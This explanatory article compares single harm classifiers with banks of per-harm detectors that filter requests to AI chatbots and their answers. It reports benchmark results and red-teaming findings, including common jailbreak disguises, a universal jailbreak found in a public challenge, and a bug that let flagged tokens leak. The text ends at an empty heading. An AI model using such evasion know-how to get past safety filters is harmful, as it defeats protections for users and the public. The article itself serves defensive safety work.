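# One classifier or many: how AI developers filter harmful requests and answers

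## How harm classifiers work and where the two designs differ

Companies that run AI chatbots and coding assistants screen what people ask and what the system answers. The large language model that writes the answers is trained to refuse some requests, but developers rarely rely on that training alone. They also use harm classifiers, which are automated systems, often smaller language models, that score a request, an answer or a whole exchange for harmful content. Depending on the developer, harmful content can include help with a biological weapon, working malware, encouragement of suicide or threats against an ethnic group.

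These harms have little in common, but a developer can still train a single classifier that gives one verdict covering all of them. Researchers often call this design monolithic. A developer can instead run a detector bank, which combines the verdicts of separate classifiers that each cover one category of harm. Many published systems fall somewhere between the two designs.

### One message through a filter

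When a user asks a chatbot about a plant toxin, an input classifier reads the message before the main model writes anything and gives it a score, usually an estimated probability of harm. The system acts on any score above a threshold the developer set in advance. The input often includes more than the user typed. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, by the AI company Anthropic, the checks on its Claude Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a document that somebody else wrote can trigger a block.

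If the message passes, the main model starts to answer and an output classifier checks what it writes. Users expect to see text as the model produces it, so the classifier has to judge unfinished answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe an output classifier at Anthropic that gives a new score after every token (a word or a piece of one). They trained it to predict from each partial answer whether the complete answer would be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the score passes the threshold. The code around the classifier also has to work correctly, because text can't be taken back once it reaches the user's screen. While outside testers were attacking an early version, an implementation error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, and this bug caused one apparent break of the whole system.

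Some developers use only one of the two checks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) introduced Meta's Llama Guard 3, which can filter inputs, outputs or both. For each arrangement, Meta measured how much the rate of rule-breaking answers fell and how much the rate of mistaken refusals rose.

AI developers decide separately what happens after a classifier flags a request or answer. The simplest option is to block it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how this works in the company's interface for software developers. A block arrives as an ordinary response marked as a refusal, usually with the policy area attached: cyber, biology, work on competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, or a catch-all category called general harms. It can come before any output or partway through an answer. If it comes partway through, the software developer should discard the partial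 answer. Anthropic distinguishes these blocks from refusals by the main model, which can happen with no classifier involved.

A gentler response is fallback, in which the system has a less capable model answer the flagged request. The Claude apps show a notice when this switch happens and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. A developer could also show the original answer with a warning or refer the case to a person.

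Human review is too slow to happen before a chatbot answers, so it mostly serves to check the filter afterwards. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys abuse detection on online platforms and divides it into four stages: labelling examples, detection, review and appeals, and auditing. The classifier's scores determine which cases reach a reviewer. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that blocks the clearly harmful cases, passes the clearly harmless ones and defers the rest. This only works if the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, because confident mistakes let harm through unreviewed and needless uncertainty sends reviewers too many cases.

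Running a capable classifier over every message takes a lot of compute, so developers often build a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens everything and passes suspicious items to a more capable one. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because its flags only trigger a second check and don't block anything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade on live Anthropic traffic. Its first stage was a linear probe, a classifier that needs very little compute because it uses the main model's internal activations instead of the text. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's first stage checks for attempted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the safeguards, whereas OpenAI has used a fast model that only determines whether the content concerns a sensitive topic such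 as biology.

### Reading the request and the answer together

An output classifier that reads only the answer can miss harm that depends on the request. For example, "Yes, that amount would be enough" is harmless if the question was about flour but dangerous if it was about sleeping pills. Attackers can exploit this by getting the main model to answer in terms that look innocent without the request.

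An exchange classifier closes much of this gap. The one Cunningham and colleagues built first assesses the request alone, as an input classifier would. Then, as the main model writes, the classifier assesses each new stretch of the answer in the context of the whole conversation. This also helps with disguised requests, because their purpose often becomes clear once the model begins to respond.

To compare the two designs, Anthropic paid people to attack two versions of its filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The older version, which paired an input classifier with one that saw only outputs, had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, or 0.01871 per thousand. The exchange classifier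 had 2 in 226,000, or 0.00885 per thousand, but used about 50% more computing power.

This result is weak evidence on its own. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, and the difference between four and two could be luck. The old output classifier was also a smaller model than its replacement, so some of the gain may come from size rather than from the change in what the classifier reads. The result is more believable because later Anthropic systems with the exchange design stayed at or below the lower rate, with 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries and then 1 in about 198,000, although those systems differed in other ways as well.

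The number of harms a classifier covers does not determine how much of the conversation it reads. Both a single classifier and each detector in a bank can read whole exchanges.

### Recall, false alarms and rare harms

Two rates describe how well a classifier separates harmful items from harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Both depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more harm but also stops more innocent users. A third measure, precision, is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and it depends heavily on how common the harm is.

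Take a million exchanges of which 10 are harmful, and a filter with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 500 | about 509 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 999,490 | about 999,491 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The filter catches 9 of the 10 harmful exchanges but also flags about 500 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, is 9 in 509, or a little under 2%, even though its detection rate and false positive rate both look excellent. This is one reason the response to a flag matters so much. A wrongly flagged user loses far less by getting an answer from a somewhat weaker model than by getting no answer.

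These figures are invented but plausible. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% on live traffic. That rate includes correct catches as well as mistakes, but when harm is this rare, it nearly equals the false-positive rate. Anthropic's earlier filter was much worse for ordinary users. Sharma and colleagues found that it raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million exchanges.

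The same classifier has higher precision when the harm is more common. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found self-harm content in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI, and hateful content with threats in 0.017%. At the self-harm rate, a million prompts contain 400 harmful ones. The filter from the example would catch 360 of them, again with about 500 false alarms, for a precision of roughly 42%.

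Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is nearly useless here. The example filter is right 99.95% of the time, but a filter that never flags anything is right 99.999% of the time. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their human labellers, whose agreement with the auditors could look arbitrarily high because nearly everything was harmless. They switched to checking, for each category, samples that a labeller or the model had marked as harmful. Researchers who compare classifiers often set them to the same false-alarm rate, then measure how much harm each one catches. Anthropic, for instance, set the thresholds in its exchange-classifier test so that each system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

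### From one model to many

Developers mixed the two designs from early on. Before 2022 the best-known tools were narrow, such as Jigsaw's Perspective API, which scored online comments for toxicity. OpenAI's 2022 system covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, plus a severe subcategory for each of the first three. Markov and colleagues built it as one shared language model with eight small output layers, one per category, and found that this caused less interference between categories than a single output layer for all eight. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022), published the same month, defined moderation as a single harmless-or-harmful decision under a given policy, which a system could make by combining scores from several subtasks. In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a classifier for conversations with AI systems.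 In *Llama Guard* (2023), Inan, Upasani and colleagues criticized existing tools because they did not separate the risk in a user's question from the risk in an AI's answer, enforced a fixed policy, did not let outsiders retrain them and ran on small models. They adapted a language model with seven billion parameters using 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, and could switch it from judging questions to judging answers by rewording its instructions.

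The designs now in use or under study range from simple to more detailed classification. The simplest models only label content safe or unsafe, without naming the kind of harm. The classifier of Pham and colleagues, which has 600 million parameters, works this way. It is trained to give the same verdict whether a harmful case appears as a single prompt, a long conversation or the log of an AI agent using tools.

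A single model can also name categories of harm. Llama Guard first writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories that the content violates. It can also judge content against just one category if the instructions list only that one. To teach it to ignore harms outside the list, its developers included training examples in which they had removed the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe".

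A model of this kind is close to a policy-conditioned classifier, which reads the written rules when it runs and judges content by them. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach by giving a general-purpose model a long definition of one category, with examples and notes on borderline cases, and running the model again for each additional category.

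A developer can instead train several specialised models and put a router in front of them, a model that decides which specialists should examine each message. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes five specialists, which cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. The router can pick one, several or none. Each chosen specialist returns the violated categories in its own field or the word "none", and the system reports all the violations they find. If the router picks no specialist, the message passes as safe, so the specialists cannot catch a harmful message that the router mistakes for a harmless one.

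Fully separate detectors remove that risk. Each detector checks every message using its own rules, training data and threshold, so no earlier filter can clear a message before they check it. This requires one classifier run per category for every message, which adds a lot of computation unless each detector needs very little or they all sit behind a shared first stage. A shared first stage, however, could again clear harmful messages before the detectors check them.

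"One or many" can refer to the written rules, the training data, the model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or the thresholds, and a system may be single in one respect and split in another. OpenAI's 2022 system used nearly all the same weights to produce eight scores, and a developer could set a different threshold for each. A general-purpose model that judges one category at a time has one set of weights and many sets of rules. Mo and colleagues' five specialist classifiers have separate weights, but they all started as copies of the same small model and learned from parts of one dataset, labelled under one taxonomy (the shared list of harm categories and their definitions).

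The response to a flag can also differ by category. On Claude Opus 5, a cybersecurity request that the classifiers flag may go to the older Opus 4.8, while Anthropic offers no such fallback for biology. Either a bank of separate detectors or one model with several outputs could produce this behavior, so the category name on a refusal does not show how many models the developer uses.

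## The case for one model across all harms

Many developers train one model to catch everything from bomb-making instructions to encouragement of suicide. The arguments for this design come from people who built such models, often because they wanted a filter that was fast, cheap or easy to adapt. No group of researchers advocates it on principle.

### What different harms have in common

People tend to disguise harmful requests in the same few ways, whatever the subject. They present the request as fiction, claim to have authorization, split it into innocent-looking pieces or encode it. A single classifier that learns to recognize a harmful request about drugs inside a role-play may also recognize one about malware, while separate detectors for each harm must each learn the disguise from their own examples. The classifier in *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) has an output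 for 11 jailbreak strategies, which it uses whatever the harm. The company Astroware AI trained the classifier in *HALOGUARD 1.0* (2026) on more than 60 kinds of disguise.

Sharing one model also carries a risk, because the model can learn a false sign of harm and apply it to every subject. For an early version of HaloGuard, the developers translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence. The developers now translate harmless prompts too, and they apply each disguise, such as role-play, to both harmful and harmless prompts, so that neither a foreign script nor a disguise indicates harm.

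Pooling should also help with rare harms. A separate detector needs enough examples of its category, and for some categories developers have very few. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) describe a test set for the gaming platform Roblox, for which people attacked a chatbot and policy experts labelled its answers. Of the 2,872 examples, 124 involve illegal or regulated goods, 14 involve child exploitation and only 1 involves intellectual property. They trained a single classifier with eight billion parameters on about 384,000 examples from several sources. They kept each source's taxonomy and treated every category as a separate task, so that the model would learn to apply definitions it had not seen before. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) likewise recommends that developers use one model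 that reads written rules if they lack the examples to train a good classifier for each risk.

Researchers could test this argument directly by training the same model with and without the common categories and comparing its recall on the rare ones. The available evidence is less direct because it mostly shows that models can handle categories that are defined differently, rather than categories with few examples.

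A model that has learned what harmful requests look like in general might also flag a harm that nobody put on the list. A bank of separate classifiers has no detector for that harm unless its developer adds a catch-all. One model is also simpler to run and test. Pham and colleagues, who built the yes-or-no classifier UniGuard, complain that developers otherwise have to combine "a zoo of guardrails".

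### Answering only yes or no

WildGuard, which Han and colleagues released in 2024, is an influential early yes-or-no classifier. It has seven billion parameters and predicts whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. Researchers usually report such a model's performance as F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R) and is high only when both are high. In a comparison by Zaratiana and colleagues, WildGuard's F1 averaged 88.0% on five sets of prompts and 82.4% on four sets of responses, while the best newer models reached 89.4% and 84.1%. The developers of GLiGuard, Roblox's classifier and UniGuard all drew on WildGuard's training data, which consists of about 87,000 mostly synthetic examples.

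Pham and colleagues built UniGuard, which is less than a tenth of WildGuard's size, to work across formats. Existing classifiers for prompts, for the logs of AI agents and for custom rules tend to fail outside the format they were trained on. The developers took 1,000 cases from public datasets and prepared versions of each in up to five formats, from a single prompt to the log of several agents working together. They then trained the model for three goals at once. It had to label each version correctly, and its internal activations had to be similar for versions of the same case and different for different cases. Its confidence also had to match how reliably it judged each case across versions, with a heavier penalty for overconfidence than for underconfidence.

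This worked well on unfamiliar formats. F1 on a benchmark of agent logs rose from 9.8% for the starting model to 66.4%, and on two benchmarks where the verdict depends on supplied rules, it rose from 4.3% to 64.8% and from 56.7% to 74.9%. Without the second training goal, the average was 20.5 points lower. Specialized models still scored higher in their own formats, but some did very badly in others. PolicyGuard-4B, for instance, scored 87.6% on its own benchmark of rule violations and 7.1% on agent logs.

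UniGuard is therefore good evidence for using one model across formats, but much weaker evidence for using one across harms. The experiment varied the format of the cases and did not show whether learning about fraud helps a model recognize self-harm. Pham and colleagues do not claim that UniGuard can handle entirely new areas of harm.

A yes-or-no output also limits how the system can respond. A developer who wants to block weapons requests but offer support to someone in distress needs to know which of the two the classifier has detected.

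### Keeping the categories inside one model

Meta's Llama Guard solves this by naming the categories that a message violates. Llama Guard 3 uses 13 categories, including violent crimes, defamation, privacy, indiscriminate weapons and elections. Because the list is ordinary text in the prompt, a developer who doesn't want to filter election content can delete that entry and keep the same weights. The drawback is that the model has to generate its answer one token at a time.

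GLiGuard has only 300 million parameters and doesn't generate its answers as text. It also receives the category names as part of its input, each preceded by a special marker, but it processes the names and the message together, using the context on both sides of each word. After a single pass, the model's internal representation at each marker reflects both the category and the message. A small network, shared by all categories, turns each representation into a score, and a category counts as present if its score reaches 0.5. One pass covers 14 harm categories, the 11 jailbreak strategies and the overall verdict. On short texts this took 26 milliseconds, compared with 426 for Qwen3Guard, an eight-billion-parameter classifier that generates its answers as text.

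GLiGuard averaged 87.7% on the same prompt sets as WildGuard and 82.7% on the response sets, so it roughly matched a model more than 20 times its size. But it did much worse than WildGuard on XSTest, which includes harmless content that resembles harmful content, scoring 74.3% against 94.7%.

Zaratiana and colleagues also tested whether the category outputs improve the overall verdict. They compared the yes-or-no output alone with a rule that flags a message if either that output or any harm category is positive. The results for prompts follow.

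| Test set | Yes-or-no output alone (F1) | With harm categories (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 73.0% | 69.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.7% | 85.2% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 93.4% | 97.7% |
| HarmBench | 95.8% | 99.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 87.4% | 87.5% |
| Average | 87.0% | 87.7% |

The categories caught plainly harmful prompts that the general output had missed, but they also added false alarms on OpenAI's more ambiguous examples. The average for responses didn't change. This is some evidence against the idea that a general notion of harm catches more than named categories do, although the category labels were shaky because they were written by GPT-4.1 rather than by people.

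LionGuard 2, a classifier in use across Singapore's government, suggests that one small model can cover several kinds of harm. In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) used an existing OpenAI model to turn each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, then trained a small network on those numbers. The network has 850,000 parameters, with one output for each of six harm categories and a seventh for safe or unsafe. They needed only 26,207 training texts and can retrain the network in under two minutes on an ordinary processor. LionGuard 2 scored 88.1% on a benchmark in Singlish, the local mixture of English with other languages, compared with 64.0% for OpenAI's own moderation service. In Tamil, it scored only 66.6%.

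Across 43,075 test items, the safe-or-unsafe output flagged about 4% that no category output flagged. In 0.7% of cases, at least one category output flagged an item that the safe-or-unsafe output didn't. Some of the extra 4% may be harms that fit none of the six categories, and others are presumably false alarms, but the counts don't distinguish the two. Tan and colleagues could have removed the disagreement by taking the highest category score as the verdict, but they kept the safe-or-unsafe output because it performed better. It also improved the category scores, which suggests that learning about harm in general helps a model detect particular harms. This is close to the argument about borrowed data, though it isn't specific to rare categories.

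### Turning every policy into a question

A fixed list of outputs still ties the model to one taxonomy. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, removed the list and trained a model with three billion parameters to answer a single question about a piece of content, such as "Does this content promote violence?" The model never writes a sentence. The system reads off the values z that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word and converts them into a score:

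score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

A score above 0.5 counts as a violation. The developer can ask about a narrow policy or simply ask whether the content is harmful.

This format let the team combine datasets whose taxonomies don't match, because each label becomes the answer to a question. They assembled about 54.1 million examples. They paired harmful content with questions about harms it does not contain, to keep the model from answering "yes" to anything alarming. In one pair, the text is about a kidnapping, the question is about physical violence, and the answer is "no".

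Shieldstral averaged 84.9% F1 on text benchmarks, level with OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, and 83.8% on benchmarks with images. Its developers also built a test with 52 narrow categories, defined separately from the training categories. Shieldstral scored 91.3% on this test and OpenAI's model scored 94.1%, but OpenAI's model writes out a chain of reasoning before each answer, while Shieldstral produces one token.

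Pooled data alone gave the model only some of its ability to apply the new taxonomy. A version trained only on public datasets had an F1 of 61.1% on that taxonomy, with a precision of 90.8% and a recall of 46.0%, so it missed more than half of the violations. Some of what it had learned carried over to the new categories, although 10 of the 12 broad classes in the test taxonomy have a loose counterpart in the training one. When the team added 4.4 million generated examples that teach fine distinctions between neighbouring categories, recall rose to 95.0% and F1 to 84.4%.

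The format also requires more computation, because a developer who wants a separate answer for each of 13 categories has to run the model 13 times.

### Judging several policies at once

OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, have roughly 120 and 20 billion parameters. They are policy-conditioned classifiers that reason step by step before they give a verdict. Developers can change the rules by editing the policy text, whereas a conventional classifier learns its rules from thousands of labelled examples, without the policy, and has to be retrained when they change. OpenAI recommends this approach for new or fast-changing harms and for nuanced subjects that smaller classifiers handle poorly, provided that speed matters less than a good, explainable label.

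OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a demanding test of whether one model can apply several policies at once. OpenAI gave the model the policies together and counted a response as correct only if the model's labels matched the reference labels under every policy.

| Model | Inputs with every label correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal tool) | 52.2% |
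| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (no policy training) | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b (no policy training) | 32.1% |

Training on policies raised scores by 11 to 14 points over the models OpenAI started from. It also let a model with 20 billion parameters match gpt-5-thinking, a far larger general-purpose model. The best system still got at least one label wrong on nearly half of the inputs.

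This sounds worse than it is, because the measure falls steeply as policies are added. If a model is right about each of k policies with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets them all right with probability p to the power k.

| Accuracy on each policy | 1 policy | 5 policies | 10 policies | 20 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
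| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. If errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each of 5 policies, or about 96% on each of 20. Real errors tend to cluster on difficult inputs, so the true decline is probably gentler than in the table. All errors also count equally, so blocking a threat under the wrong policy scores the same as letting it through. The same arithmetic would apply to a detector bank, which OpenAI did not test here, so the result shows that labelling many policies correctly is hard, but not that one model is the wrong tool for it.

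Scores are much higher on simpler tests where the only decision is harmful or harmless. Several of the models above have scores on the moderation examples that OpenAI published in 2022.

| Model | Parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 1.0 (smaller version) | 0.8 billion | 83.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 20 billion | 82.9% |
| UniGuard | 0.6 billion | 78.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 73.5% |
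| WildGuard | 7 billion | 72.1% |
| LionGuard 2 | 0.00085 billion, plus OpenAI's text model | 70.5% |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 69.0% |

Small gaps in this table mean little, since the teams ran their tests separately and mapped categories differently. Llama Guard 4, for example, scored 73.5% in Zaratiana and colleagues' comparison and 77.5% in Tan and colleagues'. Even so, the ranking doesn't follow model size.

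OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that developers may prefer to train one for more complex risks. This favours dedicated training data for important harms, and OpenAI says it despite having good reason to promote its flexible model. The model's reasoning also takes enough time and compute that OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what its internal version examines.

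### Whether the models follow the rules they read

Accepting a written policy is useful only if the policy changes the verdict. To test this, *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) took content that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the list and ran the classifier again. The content was now allowed, so a model that follows the list should change its verdict to safe.

Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, gave the correct new verdict in 64% of cases, and a version that reasons first did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained specifically to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%. In the rest, it kept flagging content that no rule on the list prohibited. This is a poor result for a model meant to follow supplied rules, although the comparison is a little unfair to DynaGuard. A model that leans towards answering "safe" may pass this test by default, and plain Qwen3-4B missed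 many violations when all the rules were present.

The order of the rules also affected the results, although it should make no difference. When Li and colleagues rearranged the list, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B stayed at about 77%, but its verdicts on individual items were consistent only 89% of the time. All the models did use the rules to some extent. When the researchers removed every rule, the models' accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points as they began to call nearly everything safe.

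These failures complicate the argument that a general notion of harm is an advantage. A model that keeps flagging content after the rule against it is removed is relying on a notion of harm it learned in training. A developer worried about unforeseen dangers may welcome that, but it is a malfunction for the operator of a cybersecurity tool who deliberately removed the rule against discussing exploits.

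Li and colleagues trained their own model, LPG-4B, to avoid the problem. They varied the policy list between training examples so that the model could not memorize it, and required each unsafe verdict to name the violated rule. The model works out the user's intent and the relevant rules in ten internal steps that it never writes down, which makes it about 11 times faster than the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. On one benchmark it reached 96.9% accuracy, against 81.7% for DynaGuard-8B, but it had trained on other examples from the same dataset. On a harder benchmark with shuffled lists and deleted rules, it led by only 72.2% to 71.8%. Following a long list of rules is therefore still difficult, even for a model built to do it. The experiments did not include gpt-oss-safeguard, which might do better because of its training and step-by-step reasoning.

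### Weak categories behind a single label

Critics can object that one overall verdict makes it easy to overlook a category in which the model performs badly. If a test contains 990 insults and 10 requests about weapons, a classifier that catches every insult and no weapons request has a recall of 99%. On the Singlish benchmark where LionGuard 2 had an overall F1 of 88.1%, its category scores ranged from 40.0% for violence to 77.2% for milder sexual content. These scores somewhat overstate the danger, because a violent threat that the model flags as misconduct lowers the violence score but still gets caught, but they do show that a model can have a good overall score and still perform much worse on individual harms.

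HaloGuard's developers respond by keeping a single model but dividing harms into much narrower categories. They wrote 29 policies on harmful content, divided into 2,416 subcategories, and another 17 policies on ordinary harmless requests, divided into 524. They generated training examples for each subcategory so that the data would include rare harms that examples of a broad category such as "violence" might leave out. Every harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary. For example, instructions for arson are paired with questions about how investigators detect it. The developers argue that this pairing requires narrow categories, because "violence" as a whole has no obvious harmless counterpart.

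The finished model chooses among 75 labels rather than thousands. Each label combines a verdict with a policy category, and the system reduces the result to safe or unsafe. Developers can still use the detailed subcategories to trace a failure and generate more examples where the model is weak.

The smaller version averaged 90.9% F1 across seven prompt benchmarks, ahead of every open classifier in the comparison, including one with 27 billion parameters. The version with four billion parameters averaged about 92%. The smaller version wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The developers attribute most of the apparent misses to labeling mistakes in the benchmarks, but they judged those cases against their own policies, so this is not an independent check.

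HaloGuard's lowest score on any of the seven benchmarks was 83.5%, while five of its eight rivals fell below 70% on at least one. The developers attribute this consistency to their training data. The scores only partly rule out weak categories, because each benchmark mixes many kinds of harm, and a model can do well on all seven while missing a kind that is rare in each. The taxonomy makes it possible to measure recall separately for each subcategory, which would show whether HaloGuard has such weaknesses.

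HaloGuard's approach also gives up some of the original simplicity. Its developers set a separate threshold for each of the 75 labels, favouring recall for the most dangerous categories and fewer false alarms for subjects with many legitimate uses. Like a bank of detectors, the system has separate written rules, training examples and thresholds for different harms, but it uses a single set of weights.

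## The case for a separate detector for each harm

Unlike HaloGuard, a detector bank also gives each harm its own weights, so retraining the biology detector can't change what the self-harm detector flags. Most of the evidence for this design comes from companies that built a detector for one dangerous subject, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They rarely compared these detectors with a classifier for all harms, so their work is stronger evidence that narrow detectors can be good and inexpensive than that they are better than a single classifier.

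### What each harm needs

Detectors for some harms require knowledge that an AI company doesn't have. To build one for nuclear weapons, Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the agency's staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, worded to avoid revealing secrets. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, tested it on synthetic prompts to protect its users' privacy, and revised it after the agency checked the results.

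In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its verdicts were right. But the test was small. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that it used more than 300 prompts. If the total was close to 300, the three percentages imply that only about 80 prompts were harmless. With so few, the true false-positive rate on harmless nuclear conversations could still be almost 4%. On real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged people who were discussing news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless.

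Anthropic could instead have added the nuclear examples to a single classifier's training data. But then any retraining, even to detect insults better, could have changed how it classified nuclear content, and the agency would have had to check it again.

Harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones also differ from subject to subject. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that the company Reflection AI built only for cyberattacks. The company had to draw the line between harmless and harmful separately for each technique. Writing a security patch is always harmless, deploying a worm is always harmful, and scanning a network can be either, depending on the purpose. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar detector at Google DeepMind, for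 which cybersecurity experts collected harmless requests that look like attacks, such as questions about how a famous data breach happened. A classifier can't learn from these examples where to draw the line on suicide or biology. Alfano and colleagues expect that a detector for biological weapons would need its own data, policies and tests.

How serious a mistake is, and how a developer should respond, also depend on the harm. When Kramár and colleagues set the threshold of their cyber detector, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and a missed attack two and a half times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless security question. These weights make sense for cyber because it resembles everyday programming, and a detector that often interrupts ordinary users is useless. For nerve agents, a developer would probably accept many more false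 alarms to avoid one missed answer.

A single classifier that scores each category separately can also have a different threshold and response for each one, as in HaloGuard. The arguments from severity and response therefore count only against classifiers that output only yes or no. The arguments from expertise and data also apply to classifiers with category scores, because they concern what the classifier's weights have learned.

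### Building a detector for chemical weapons

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic describe in unusual detail how to build a detector for one subject. They started with a constitution, written rules that list restricted and allowed content. The one they published covers only chemical weapons. It restricts help with acquiring, making or deploying the most dangerous substances listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and help with evading controls on these and some less dangerous ones.

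The list of allowed content is much longer. It includes school chemistry and gardening advice, but also ransomware, hacking into hospitals and planning a school shooting. Anthropic considers the last three unacceptable, but lists them as harmless here because this detector is supposed to ignore all harms outside its subject and leave them to other safeguards.

The team then had a version of Claude without safety training write requests that covered both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers, and removed any refusals. To make the examples more varied, they translated and paraphrased them and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. They trained one classifier for requests and another for answers, using these examples and ordinary requests from contractors. Both classifiers were based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. The team chose thresholds that caught as many attacks as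 possible without exceeding fixed limits on false alarms.

Adding the examples of allowed content improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40% at the same false-alarm limits. Leaving out any one of the three groups (harmless chemistry, other harmless requests and unrelated harms) made the classifiers worse. A narrow detector therefore benefits from training on other harms as examples of what it should ignore.

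Sharma and colleagues also tried building classifiers from a version of Claude that already had general safety training, but these did worse than classifiers built from the raw model. They suspect that safety training creates habits, such as treating every discussion of explosives as harmful, that conflict with the detector's rules. This seems to contradict the idea that a general notion of harm helps with particular harms. But a version trained further to be helpful at any cost also did worse than the raw model, so the problem may be earlier fine-tuning of any kind.

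The last step was red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early prototype, whose rules covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a filter that refuses so much should be hard to break.

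The improved version, which used the chemical-weapons rules, was far more practical. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model. Anthropic then let the public attack it for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants who got past at least one of eight questions spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days, but one team had found a universal jailbreak by the end of the week.

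### Lifting one filter for the people it obstructs

A chemical-weapons detector mostly makes its mistakes on questions about chemistry. When Sharma and colleagues ran the improved version on 1,000 harmless-looking chemistry conversations, it blocked 3.4% of them that the main model would have answered, about nine times the rate on ordinary traffic. It also flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a broad academic test and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so the detector's limited grasp of chemistry was part of the problem.

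Separate detectors let a developer relax one filter for the users it affects most, many of whom the developer can identify. For example, it can verify that a customer is a chemical laboratory and lift the chemical detector for that customer, while keeping the filters for malware and self-harm on. Anthropic runs access programmes for vetted users alongside Claude Fable 5. If a new attack appears in one subject, the developer can also tighten that detector for everyone without adding refusals in other subjects.

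Turning off a single yes-or-no classifier for a chemistry laboratory would remove protection against every harm. With a classifier that names categories, the developer can ignore only the chemistry verdicts. This works only if the classifier assigns harms to the right category. If it also has a general safe-or-unsafe output, as LionGuard 2 does, that output would still block the chemists' requests.

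### Making the detector cheaper

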